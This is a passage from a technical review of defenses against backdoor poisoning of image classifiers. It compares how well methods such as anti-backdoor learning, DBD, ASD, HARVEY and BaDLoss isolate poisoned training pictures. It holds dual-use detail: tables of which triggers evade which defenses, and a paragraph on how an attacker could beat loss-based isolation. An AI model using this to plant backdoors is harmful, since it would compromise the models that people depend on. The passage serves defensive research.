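| LBA | 0.06% | 80.52% |
| FC | 0.08% | 82.36% |
| SIG | 0.09% | 88.27% |
| BadNets | 3.04% | 86.11% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 87.46% |
| DFST | 5.33% | 79.78% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 84.06% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 85.34% |
| CBA | 29.81% | 84.66% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. Seven attacks ended below 6%, but the composite attack still succeeded almost a third of the time, and Blend and Dynamic about a sixth. Those higher rates are enough for a working backdoor for many purposes, since an attacker can often try several pictures.

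Across these attacks, faster learning did not make a backdoor easier to remove. Anti-backdoor learning reduced the success rates of SIG, FC and LBA to below 0.1%, although their loss fell most slowly, which should have made them hard for a defense based on early loss. Blend and Dynamic, which the network learned quickly, were among the hardest to remove. Speed may not have mattered because the network learned even the slow attacks well before epoch 20, when the defense ranks examples by loss.

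Li and colleagues suspect that Blend's trigger merges with the background and resembles patterns in clean pictures, which would make it harder to isolate and unlearn. They give the same explanation for SIG, against which another defense did slightly better on GTSRB, but that explanation doesn't fit SIG's 0.09% on CIFAR-10.

Another of their experiments suggests that gradient ascent can remove Blend if it has suitable examples. They took a trained, backdoored network and 500 clean pictures, and used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct likely triggers from the network itself. Gradient ascent with these triggers brought Blend down to 1.17%. This suggests that the problem lies in the isolated set, although Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue singled out only WaNet as hard to isolate. The experiment didn't include Dynamic. Its triggers differ from picture to picture, so unlearning 500 of them may carry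 over less well to the others.

On GTSRB, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 99.38% to 7.27%. On the 12-class ImageNet subset, the average for four attacks fell from 99.63% to 6.00%. Blend was again the hardest attack to defend against, with a remaining success rate of 24.59% on GTSRB and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset.

Li and colleagues also tested three older defenses that repair a network after it has learned the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 75.07%, mode connectivity repair 24.38%, and neural attention distillation 20.40%. Neural attention distillation did worse than ABL on average, even though it used 5% of clean data, which ABL doesn't need. But it reduced the Blend attack's success rate to 4.56%, much lower than ABL did.

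### The cost in clean accuracy

A defender who uses ABL on every dataset will often use it on unpoisoned data. The 500 isolated pictures are then the easiest clean ones, and unlearning them lowers accuracy without removing any backdoor. Li and colleagues measured drops of 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (from 89.12% to 88.41%), 1.5 points on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset.

Among networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the defended ones appear to be more accurate than the undefended ones, averaging 84.76% against 83.55%. Data augmentation probably explains some of this difference, because the defended networks trained for 60 epochs with random crops, flips and cutout (blanking out a small square), while the undefended ones trained without augmentation. The defended networks still averaged more than four points below the 89.12% of a network trained on clean data. The claim in the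 paper's abstract that they match networks trained on clean data holds for CL and nearly for SIG, but not for most other attacks.

The published accuracies may also leave out the worst damage. In one of the released logs, the clean accuracies are fractions of 9,000 test pictures, although CIFAR-10 has 10,000. The test set has 9,000 pictures outside the target class, and these are the natural ones to use for measuring attack success. If the researchers also measured clean accuracy on these pictures, they left out the target class. Unlearning is most likely to harm that class, because successful isolation picks out pictures with the target label and gradient ascent then trains the network not to give that label.

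Later tests found a larger loss of clean accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger used the same small network on CIFAR-10 and recorded a drop from 89.64% to 82.82% over six attacks, even though they picked the best threshold for each attack separately, which a real defender could not do.

### More poison, and less

ABL isolates 1% of the data regardless of how much is poisoned. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 to see at what rates the defense stops working. The table gives the attack success rate after the defense.

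| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.01% | 3.16% | 8.58% | 13.36% |
| 10% | 3.04% | 3.81% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

Results against BadNets hardly changed even when 35,000 of the 50,000 pictures (70%) carried the patch, but at that rate the defense failed against Blend and Dynamic. The formula for the unlearning stage would predict some weakening. The push away from the backdoor is 11 times the pull toward it at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only twice as strong at 50% and about 1.4 times at 70%. This explanation works only if the last stage included the remaining pictures. It also doesn't explain why the BadNets results hardly changed, since the ratio is the same there.

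Such high rates are mainly a stress test. With half the data poisoned, clean accuracy was 61–71% with the defense and 66–75% without it, so the networks were of little use either way. Li and colleagues say that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

Low poisoning rates are more realistic. At 1%, the isolated set has exactly as many places as there are poisoned pictures, so every clean picture in it leaves a poisoned one out. Even so, attack success with the defense was lower than at 10% for all four attacks in the table. It was close to zero for SIG and CL, which had reached only 62.13% and 54.39% without a defense. Li and colleagues don't report the precision at this rate, so it isn't clear whether the isolated set was still almost entirely poisoned or a less pure one was enough.

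With still less poison, ranking examples by early loss can fail to isolate the poisoned ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that networks fit clean examples first when an attack is weak.

Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows about the defense could force the poisoned examples to keep a high loss. They wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet shown how to do this without control over the training procedure, and they left the question to future work. However, the attacker only needs 500 clean pictures to have a lower loss than the poisoned ones at epoch 20, which is easier than keeping the poisoned examples' loss above the threshold. The network can then learn the trigger during the 60 ordinary epochs that follow, and the last stage will unlearn the wrong pictures.

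## Later defenses that split the training set by loss

Anti-backdoor learning isolates only a sample of the poisoned pictures and leaves the rest in the training set, so the network has to unlearn the backdoor afterward. Most later defenses need very high recall because they try to find all the poisoned pictures, so that a network can train on the others without learning the trigger.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, describe such defenses as maintaining two pools of data. The network uses the labels in the clean pool but not those in the polluted pool. Many defenses fill the pools by ranking pictures by loss. Some, including anti-backdoor learning, treat a low loss as a sign of poison, while others treat a high loss as the sign.

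Both can be right, because the loss depends on what the network has learned. The table compares the frog with the patch to a clean frog.

| What the network has learned | Loss on a poisoned frog labeled "bird" | Loss on a clean frog labeled "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the trigger | Low | High |
| The ordinary classes but not the trigger | High | Low |
| Both | Low | Low |

Ordinary training ends in the last row, so a defense has to keep its network in one of the other two.

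Treating high loss as a sign of poison also works only when the poisoned picture has the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned picture of a bird is still labeled "bird", so a network that recognizes birds gives it a low loss despite the patch. Dirty-label attacks also include a few correctly labeled poisoned pictures. If an attacker picks CIFAR-10 pictures at random, about a tenth already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct.

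### Decoupled training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, tried to train a network that recognizes ordinary pictures but not the trigger. Their decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) has three stages:

1. All layers except the last train on the pictures without labels. The network learns to give similar representations to two randomly distorted copies of the same picture, a technique known as SimCLR.
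2. The defender freezes these layers and trains only the last one, using all the labels. The half of the training set with the lowest loss then counts as credible.
3. The whole network trains on all the pictures but uses only the labels of the credible half. This is semi-supervised learning.

Without labels, nothing in the first stage connects the patch with "bird", and the distortions often damage the patch. Huang and colleagues plotted the representations for BadNets and CL. The poisoned pictures formed their own cluster in an ordinarily trained network, but lay close to pictures of their true class in the self-supervised one. A single final layer can't easily label one frog "bird" while labeling the frogs around it "frog", so the loss on the poisoned frog stays high.

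With 5% poison on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, the defense cut the attack success rate to between 0.39% and 1.73% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. It also cut the rate for CL to at most 0.34%, even though that attack's labels are correct. A network that already represents birds well may rely little on the patch to classify them. Clean accuracy fell by two to five percentage points across these attacks.

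The defense depends heavily on its first stage. In one control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the self-supervised layers with ordinarily trained ones and left the other stages unchanged. Attack success stayed between 98.4% and 100%. The ordinary layers had learned the trigger, so the poisoned pictures probably had a low loss and ended up in the credible half.

Later tests suggest that the same thing can happen with self-supervised layers. Zhao and Wressnegger measured what share of the poisoned pictures DBD put in the suspicious half, where a random split would put 50% of them. Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data.

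| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.96% | 85.46% | 0.45% |
| Trojan | 86.30% | 55.58% | 1.80% |
| Blend | 91.18% | 41.94% | 0.38% |
| CL | 50.46% | 50.46% | 1.00% |
| Dynamic | 21.94% | 42.10% | 0.49% |
| WaNet | 57.36% | 85.84% | 4.11% |

The best results, around 91%, are close to what the defense would score if it caught every wrongly labeled picture and missed the 10% that came from the target class. For CL, the split on CIFAR-10 was no better than chance, which is to be expected because the poisoned pictures are correctly labeled.

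On Tiny-ImageNet, almost all the poison ended up in the credible half, so recall was near zero. This means that the poisoned pictures had some of the lowest losses in the set. Zhao and Wressnegger blame the failure on overlapping losses, but overlap alone would give a recall near 50%. The network had probably learned the trigger but found the 200 ordinary classes hard, as in the first row of the table above. Treating low loss as the sign of poison would have caught nearly all of it.

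Gao and colleagues also saw DBD fail against some attacks, and they suspect its second stage is the cause. In that stage, the final layer trains for ten epochs on every label, including the attacker's, which can be enough to plant the backdoor.

D-ST, another defense from 2022, sorts pictures by how much the network's response changes when they are transformed, because the response to poisoned pictures tends to change more. It puts 20% of the data in a clean set and 5% in a poisoned set, and treats the rest as suspicious. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it stopped BadNets, Trojan and CL, but WaNet still had an attack success rate of 99.72%.

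### Adaptive splitting

DBD decides once, after its second stage, which network to trust for the initial split. The adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD) of Gao and colleagues starts with a small clean pool and revises it throughout training. Unlike DBD, it needs a few trusted pictures, ten per class. All the training pictures begin in the polluted pool, without labels. The network always trains on both pools by minimizing

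$$L = \sum_{\text{clean pool}} \ell_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{polluted pool}} \ell_{\text{unlabeled}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the unlabeled pictures. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 120 epochs.

For the first 60 epochs, the defense adds ten pictures per class to the clean pool every five epochs. It chooses the pictures with the lowest loss in each class, so that no class is missing from the small pool. The pool has to grow slowly. When Gao and colleagues added pictures faster, many poisoned ones got in, especially under the WaNet and CL attacks.

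From epoch 60 to 90, the defense fills the clean pool with the half of the training set that has the lowest loss, regardless of class. Dropping the class quotas helps keep poisoned examples out. With a quota for "bird", the defense can run out of easy bird pictures and have to accept frog pictures that carry the trigger and are labeled "bird". When it ranks the whole set together, it can use easy pictures from other classes instead.

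By then the network has learned most clean pictures but not the trigger. The pictures with high loss are the poisoned ones and the hard clean ones, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle. To become more accurate, the network needs to learn from the hard clean pictures, but their loss is about as high as that of the poisoned ones.

For the last 30 epochs, ASD therefore measures how fast the loss falls. At each epoch, the defender copies the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole training set, using all the labels. In the published version, only the last three layers of the copy change. The defender then computes

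$$\text{reduction} = \text{loss before the extra epoch} - \text{loss after it}$$

and moves the pictures with the smallest reduction into the clean pool. The copy is then thrown away, so the main network does not learn the trigger from it.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to the labels of two images, a frog with the trigger and a bird seen from an odd angle. Each image then has a cross-entropy loss of 3.91. After the extra epoch, the copy has learned the trigger and assigns 0.98 to the frog's label but only 0.05 to the bird's, so their losses fall by 3.89 and 0.92. Gao and colleagues observed this pattern under BadNets, where the poisoned losses dropped to about zero in that single epoch. ASD thus uses both signs of poison, a high loss while the network has not learned the trigger and a very fast fall once a copy trains on it.

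In tests with six attacks, mostly with 5% of the training data poisoned, ASD left attack success rates of at most 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on an ImageNet subset. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.3%, compared with 94.2% without a defense. Leaving out the last stage lowered accuracy to about 80%, so accuracy depends heavily on the hard pictures.

The defense still worked when up to three of the trusted pictures were poisoned, but with four, Blend and CL succeeded almost every time. Gao and colleagues also replaced the trusted CIFAR-10 pictures with 100 from ImageNet, and none of the four attacks they tried succeeded more than 3.5% of the time.

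### Networks that learn the trigger on purpose

A defender can also try to make a network learn the trigger and as little else as possible. In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a "victim" network that learns the trigger and serves as a detector, and a "beneficiary" network that the defender wants to use.

The victim trains on everything for one epoch. From then on, it trains only on suspicious pictures, which teaches it the trigger better and delays the learning of clean pictures. To choose them, Zhu and colleagues use the entropy of its prediction instead of the loss:

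$$e = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is low when the network is confident in any class, whether or not that class matches the label. With ten classes, a label probability of 0.99 means an entropy of at most 0.08, compared with 2.30 for even odds, so pictures with a very low loss always have low entropy too. A confident mistake has low entropy but high loss. The researchers rescale entropy to lie between 0 and 1 and lower the threshold for suspicion to 0.2 over three epochs on CIFAR-10.

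The beneficiary model trains on the images that remain after filtering, but filtering alone was often not enough. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, it left an attack success rate of 10.01% for BadNets, 76.70% for Blend, 90.97% for WaNet and 93.04% for Dynamic. The full method adds two more safeguards, which brought all four rates down to 1.13% or less.

One safeguard blends the part of a picture that most strongly activates the network with the same area of another picture, which tends to break up the trigger. The other subtracts the victim's predicted probabilities from the new labels that the beneficiary later assigns to the suspicious pictures. If the beneficiary wrongly labels a triggered frog "bird" and the victim gives "bird" a probability of 0.98, only 0.02 of that label remains. The low final figures are therefore weak evidence of how well early confidence separates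 poisoned pictures from clean ones.

Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), from Chen and colleagues, uses loss only to get started. After training with local gradient ascent, it takes the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss as a sample of the poison and the 20% with the highest loss as a sample of the clean data. It then compares how the two samples activate each channel of the network (a channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes). For each channel, the method calculates

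$$d = \max_{\text{poison sample}} f \;-\; (\mu + 3\sigma)$$

where $f$ is the activation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the clean sample. A large $d$ means that at least one suspect activates the channel far more than clean pictures normally do. The method picks the channels with the largest $d$ in each layer, adds up their activations for every picture in the training set, and divides the totals into a high group and a low group. The low group joins the clean sample, which makes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ more accurate, and the process repeats.

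Because $d$ uses the maximum over the poison sample, the sample needs only a few poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues filled up to 80% of it with clean pictures and still found at least 99.7% of the poison in all five attacks they tried. Anti-backdoor learning, by contrast, needs an isolated set that is mostly poison. Chen and colleagues did not test a sample with no poison, which early loss can produce when a network learns the trigger late.

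With 5% poison on CIFAR-10, PIPD found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned pictures over seven attacks and wrongly isolated 0.06% of the clean ones (about 30 pictures). The seven did not include WaNet, one of the hardest attacks for other defenses, but WaNet's success rate was only 0.91% after the full defense. With 20% poison, PIPD needed more than one round. Attack success was still 99.81% for BadNets and 98.73% for Blend after one round, but fell below 1% for both after three.

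Chen and colleagues also report that anti-backdoor learning found 94.76% of the BadNets pictures and wrongly isolated 0.68% of the clean ones. With 5% of the training set poisoned, it isolated about 2,700 pictures, or 5.4% of the set. Isolating the usual 1% would have found at most 20% of the poisoned pictures. Isolation by early loss can thus find most of the poison if the defender happens to choose an isolation rate close to the poisoning rate.

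In the final training, PIPD applies gradient ascent to an isolated picture only while the network still predicts its label. Once the network stops predicting the attacker's label, the picture has no further effect. This avoids the extreme losses seen in the training logs of anti-backdoor learning. Clean accuracy stayed high as attack success fell.

Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses two models to separate the trigger's influence from that of the real content, without sorting the pictures into two sets. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that CBD treats the trigger as a confounder, a hidden factor that makes pictures and labels appear related. The first model trains on the poisoned data for only a few epochs, so it should learn the trigger but little else. The second then trains to be as independent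 of the first as possible, so that it avoids the features the first one uses.

CBD depends heavily on when its first model stops training. According to Zhao and Wressnegger, its designers chose the best of 3, 5 and 8 epochs for different attacks, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. On GTSRB, the Dynamic attack succeeded 99.36% of the time against a ResNet-18 defended by CBD. Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that networks learn clean traffic signs so quickly that the first model does not differ enough from a clean model.

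### HARVEY

Zhao and Wressnegger's defense, HARVEY, uses a network that learns the backdoor but performs poorly on everything else. They argue that this is easier than training a network to learn everything except the backdoor, because a trigger is simpler than ten or 200 ordinary classes.

HARVEY trains normally for 20 epochs, then puts the half of the pictures with the lowest loss in the suspected set. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, this set has 25,000 pictures. If it contains all 5,000 poisoned ones, 20% of the set is poisoned, double the share in the full training set.

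The defender then discards the network and starts a new one, the reference model, which goes through 20 rounds. In each round:

1. The reference model trains for ten epochs on suspected pictures. Local gradient ascent with a very low threshold of 0.01 keeps it from fitting the clean pictures among them too closely.
2. For one epoch, it unlearns the pictures that the previous split classed as clean. Gradient ascent raises their loss, but only for pictures that the model still classifies correctly.
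3. The defender computes the loss of every picture in the training set and divides the set at a fixed threshold. Pictures below the threshold are suspected.
4. The half of the suspected pictures with the lowest loss becomes the training set for the next round. If a class has almost disappeared, the defender adds a few of its pictures back.

Each round makes the reference model better at the trigger and worse at the ordinary classes, so the next split separates poisoned from clean examples more accurately. Under the WaNet attack, removing the unlearning step lowered clean accuracy after the whole defense from 93.56% to 80.89% and raised attack success from 1.22% to 8.14%.

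After the last round, the reference model is so biased toward the target class that it also gives most clean pictures of that class a low loss. If "bird" is the target, discarding all the suspected pictures would remove most of the real birds. HARVEY therefore splits the suspected set again using the reference model from the first round, which still distinguishes real birds from triggered pictures. The pictures with high loss return to the clean set. The defender discards the rest and trains a new network on the clean set in the ordinary way for 100 epochs.

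#### The threshold

HARVEY splits the data by reverse cross-entropy, whose formula $C(1-p)$ comes from swapping prediction and label in ordinary cross-entropy. With $p_k$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, and $q_k$ equal to 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others, it is

$$\ell_{\text{reverse}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the zeros become a tiny number ε. With $C = -\ln \varepsilon$ and $p$ for the probability of the label,

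$$\ell_{\text{reverse}} = -p \ln 1 + C \sum_{k \neq \text{label}} p_k = C\,(1 - p)$$

HARVEY sets the threshold for this loss at $C/2$, the middle of its range. The loss $C(1-p)$ is below $C/2$ when $p > 0.5$, whatever the value of $C$, so HARVEY marks a picture as suspect if the reference model gives the picture's label a probability above 0.5.

Zhao and Wressnegger state that ε is 10⁻⁵ and the threshold is 4.6052, but these values do not agree. With ε = 10⁻⁵, $C$ is 11.51 and half of it is 5.76. The value 4.6052 fits ε = 10⁻⁴. If they used both stated values, they made the cut at $p = 0.6$. This would make little difference as long as the reference model classifies most pictures with very high confidence.

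They credit reverse cross-entropy with much of HARVEY's success. In their experiments under BadNets, using ordinary cross-entropy instead lowered clean accuracy from 93.34% to 89.85%. But they set the threshold for ordinary cross-entropy at 5.0, so HARVEY flagged every picture whose label had a probability $p$ above 0.007 and predictably discarded too many clean ones. A threshold of 0.69 would have put the cut at $p = 0.5$ and split a given network's losses exactly as reverse cross-entropy did.

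A similar problem affects their test of reverse cross-entropy in DBD, which originally used symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted sum of the ordinary and reverse versions. Against the Blend attack, using reverse cross-entropy reduced the share of poison in the credible half from 11.61% to 6.64%, but attack success fell only from 99.91% to 96.83%. For a given network, all three losses put the same pictures in the lower half, so if the defense kept its half-and-half split, the improvement must have come from training the last layer with a different loss, or from chance.

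#### Comparison with other defenses

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with four defenses that need no trusted pictures. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 10% for every attack except CL, which altered half of the target class.

| Attack | Anti-backdoor learning | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37% | 14.65% | 0.01% | 1.48% | 0.56% |
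| Trojan | 1.24% | 99.99% | 0.22% | 1.92% | 0.93% |
| Blend | 6.59% | 99.91% | 55.48% | 5.77% | 0.58% |
| CL | 0.84% | 100% | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
| Dynamic | 6.32% | 83.23% | 22.00% | 69.10% | 0.77% |
| WaNet | 55.81% | 15.27% | 99.72% | 32.73% | 1.22% |

HARVEY was the only defense without a serious failure, though it was not always the best. On Tiny-ImageNet, the highest attack success rate against HARVEY was 0.48%, while anti-backdoor learning left the Blend attack at 99.99%, D-ST left it at 97.63%, and DBD left all six attacks at 100%. HARVEY also worked on the small WideResNet-16-1, where the highest rate against it was 1.83%, while CBD left Blend at 85.12%. A small network can learn a trigger even if it struggles with the ordinary classes, which fits the argument for learning the backdoor.

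On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY's recall was at least 98.5% for every attack, but its precision was only 56% to 75%. Against BadNets, it isolated about 9,000 images, of which 4,000 were clean. Accuracy was 93.34%, compared with 93.80% without a defense, so losing 9% of the clean data did little harm. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points with ResNet-18 and by 0.9 points with the smaller network.

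It is uncertain how much better HARVEY is than the older defenses, because their results vary widely between studies. The next table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in three studies. Gao and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5%, and the other two studies used 10%.

| Defense and attack | Zhu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning, Blend | 31.49% | 1.6% | 6.59% |
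| Anti-backdoor learning, Dynamic | 94.21% | 5.1% | 6.32% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, WaNet | 19.93% | 2.2% | 55.81% |
| DBD, Blend | 3.78% | 0.7% | 99.91% |
| DBD, Dynamic | 17.56% | 100% | 83.23% |
| DBD, WaNet | 0.11% | 0% | 15.27% |

The poisoning rate can't explain all of this, since Zhu and colleagues used the same rate as Zhao and Wressnegger, and their results still differ by up to 96 percentage points. Details of the triggers and the training, or chance, must have large effects. HARVEY's figures come from its designers, who did not compare it with PIPD or with the victim and beneficiary networks, which also need no trusted pictures.

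HARVEY is sensitive to its settings. Raising the threshold in local gradient ascent from 0.01 to 0.02 made the model learn the Dynamic and WaNet triggers less well, and the unlearning step then pushed some poisoned images to the clean side of the split, especially under Dynamic. Giving the unlearning step 1.5 times its usual weight also hurt either accuracy or the split. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't check whether the standard values suit it.

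HARVEY's initial split relies on the gap between poisoned and clean losses early in an ordinary network's training, which is usually wide at a poisoning rate of 10%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at lower rates, but most of their tests, including the comparison with other defenses, used 10%. At 20%, clean accuracy fell below 90% under the Blend and WaNet attacks.

The researchers describe HARVEY as slightly faster than anti-backdoor learning and CBD, but their measurements show the opposite. The times below are in hours.

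| Dataset | Ordinary training | Anti-backdoor learning | CBD | HARVEY | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 19.25 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.19 | 3.48 | 3.60 | 5.68 | 10.59 | 114.13 |

HARVEY takes a little less than twice as long as ordinary training. DBD takes more than 35 times as long, mostly because of its 1,000 epochs of self-supervised training.

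### Resistance to perturbation

To detect whether a network has learned a trigger, some defenses replace loss with a test of how well a picture's classification withstands an adversarial perturbation, the kind of computed noise that CL adds to its pictures. If the network relies on a strong trigger, a slight change to the pixels may not override it.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, turned to perturbations because the loss gap disappeared when they lowered the BadNets poisoning rate from 10% to 1%. They train an ordinary network, change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, and isolate the pictures whose loss stays low. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, this removed nearly all the poisoned pictures from the BadNets, Trojan and CL attacks but hardly any from Blend or WaNet. For the Dynamic attack, about 130 poisoned pictures remained, only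 0.32% of the remaining set, yet a network trained on that set still had an attack success rate of 99.93%. They therefore add adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed pictures. This brought the success rate below 7% for every attack, but clean accuracy was only 80% to 84%.

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) first makes a backdoored network unlearn some clean pictures, much as HARVEY does, and then identifies poisoned pictures by how consistent the network's predictions remain under perturbation.

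Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, count how many small steps it takes to change the network's answer. Poisoned pictures needed more steps than clean ones under all six attacks they tested, including Blend and WaNet, which conflicts with Zhao and Wressnegger's result. The different measures may explain this. The network's answer on a Blend picture may take a few more steps to change than on a clean one but still change within a limit of 2 brightness levels, so a count can detect a difference that a pass-or-fail test misses. Counting steps also has trouble with rare poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned pictures were harder to tell from clean ones, and attack success after the defense was higher.

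## Poisoned examples learned more slowly, and detection from whole loss trajectories

Anti-backdoor learning flags the pictures with the lowest loss as suspicious, while DBD and ASD flag those with the highest. In ordinary training, the right choice depends on the attack, because networks learn some poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones.

### Poison as an outlier

Many researchers have treated poisoned examples as outliers and expected networks to fit them late, because their labels conflict with those of similar clean pictures. Shen and Sanghavi's trimming relied on this idea. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues also attribute the idea to SPECTRE, a 2021 defense by Hayase and others.

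Detection based on differentially private training follows the same reasoning. This training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the updates, so no single example can change the network much. The network then learns mainly patterns that many examples share, and a few unusual pictures keep a high loss. But the limit applies to each example separately, so if 5,000 pictures share a trigger, their gradients still add up and the network may learn it despite the noise. The method should therefore work best when poison is rare, which is also when the linear example predicts a high loss on poisoned pictures.

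### Measured trajectories of seven attacks

A loss trajectory is the sequence of an example's losses over successive epochs. Alex and colleagues planted seven attacks in CIFAR-10 one at a time, trained a ResNet-50, and plotted the average trajectories of poisoned and clean pictures over 50 epochs. The poisoned trajectories differed from the clean ones in all seven attacks, but not in the same way. The network learned some attacks' pictures faster than clean ones and others more slowly, and in some attacks the poisoned pictures began with a higher loss and ended with a lower one. They also recorded a run with all seven attacks together. The table gives the five directions that the paper describes in words.

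| Attack | Trigger | Loss compared with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Four-pixel checkerboard in a corner | Fairly close to clean in the joint run |
| Single-pixel | One pixel in a corner | Higher throughout the joint run |
| Random blend | Faint noise over the whole picture | Higher at a low poisoning rate, lower at a high one |
| Frequency | Peaks added to the picture's frequencies | Higher at first, then lower, in the joint run |
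| Narcissus | Computed pattern on 25 correctly labeled pictures | Higher until epoch 10, then lower |

The other two attacks were a faint dimple pattern and a clean-label sinusoid like SIG.

The random blend gives the clearest evidence, because with the same trigger, poisoned pictures had a lower average loss than clean ones at one poisoning rate and a higher average loss at another, as the linear example predicts. At some rate in between, the two averages should be close, and a defender would see little or no gap.

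The amount of poison may also explain much of the conflict with the 2021 curves. Li and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned pictures per attack, while Alex and colleagues list 500 for every attack except Narcissus. (The figures Alex and colleagues list add up to about 6% of the training set, but they report a total of about 8% and mention a rate of 3%, so one attack probably used 1,500.) The two studies also used different networks and optimizers, which might contribute to the conflict too.

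Wu and colleagues suspect that random cropping explains their exceptional BadNets runs. It can't explain the slow attacks here if the curves come from the detection runs, because Alex and colleagues turned augmentation off for those runs on CIFAR-10. The single-pixel trigger was probably hard to learn. It succeeded on only 35% of test pictures in the joint run, so the network must have treated many of its poisoned pictures like ordinary mislabeled ones.

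But an attack can start slowly and still be strong. The frequency attack and Narcissus both began with a higher loss than clean data but ended with success rates above 99.9% in the joint run. This is further evidence against the claim that stronger attacks always make the loss fall faster.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found two more cases of high loss on CIFAR-10. One was a partial backdoor, which works only on one source class. The network learned to label airplanes with a white square as "automobile", but had to ignore the square on everything else. The loss on the poisoned airplanes was often higher than the clean loss, whereas the loss on examples poisoned with an ordinary white-square backdoor was always lower. A likely reason is that the network has to recognize airplanes before it can learn a rule that applies only to them.

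The other case was Narcissus, again with 25 poisoned pictures. The poisoned loss stayed above the clean loss for all 400 epochs, although the attack success rate reached 98%. Alex and colleagues, by contrast, saw the poisoned loss drop below the clean loss after epoch 10. The two experiments used different networks and batch sizes. A few pictures can also shift an average over 25, since a single picture with a loss of 5 adds 0.2 to it. Because Narcissus keeps the correct labels, the poisoned loss also depends on how hard the target class is.

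### Distance from known clean examples

BaDLoss, the defense that Alex and colleagues propose, looks for examples whose loss trajectories differ from those of clean examples, whether they are higher, lower or differently shaped. The idea comes from Metadata Archaeology via Probe Dynamics, an earlier method that uses the trajectories of known examples, or probes, to find unusual or mislabeled examples in a training set.

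The defender needs 250 pictures known to be clean, which stay in the training set. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

1. Train a network for 30 epochs and record the loss of every picture at the end of each epoch, which gives each picture a list of 30 numbers.
2. For each picture, find the 50 known clean pictures with the most similar lists, and compute an anomaly score from the distances to them.
3. Discard the 40% of the training set with the highest scores.
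4. Train a new network on the rest.

If $s_i$ is the trajectory of picture $i$ and $N_i$ is the set of its 50 nearest clean trajectories, the score is proportional to

$$\sum_{g \in N_i} \ln\left(\lVert s_i - g \rVert + \varepsilon\right)$$

where the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined. Using only the nearest 50 of the 250 allows for variety among clean pictures. A very easy clean picture needs to resemble only other easy ones.

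The score has no built-in direction, but it is probably more sensitive to slow learning than to fast learning, because loss has no upper limit but can't fall below zero. Suppose an easy clean picture has losses of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 over three epochs. A poisoned picture that the network learns immediately has losses near zero, so its distance from the easy picture is at most 0.83. A poisoned picture with losses of 5, 4 and 3 is at a distance of 4.0 from a hard clean picture with losses of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.2. Unusually hard clean pictures can be just as far away, and the defense will discard them before it discards the poisoned pictures that the network learns quickly.

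The results at different discard rates partly fit this explanation. In the joint run, discarding 20% of CIFAR-10 reduced the success rate of the single-pixel attack, whose loss was always high, to 2.6%. The patch attack, whose average loss was close to that of clean pictures, still succeeded 86% of the time. Its success rate dropped to 1.7% only when the defense discarded 40%. The defense can therefore catch the patch, which suggests that the loss trajectories of individual patched pictures differed from clean ones more than their average did.

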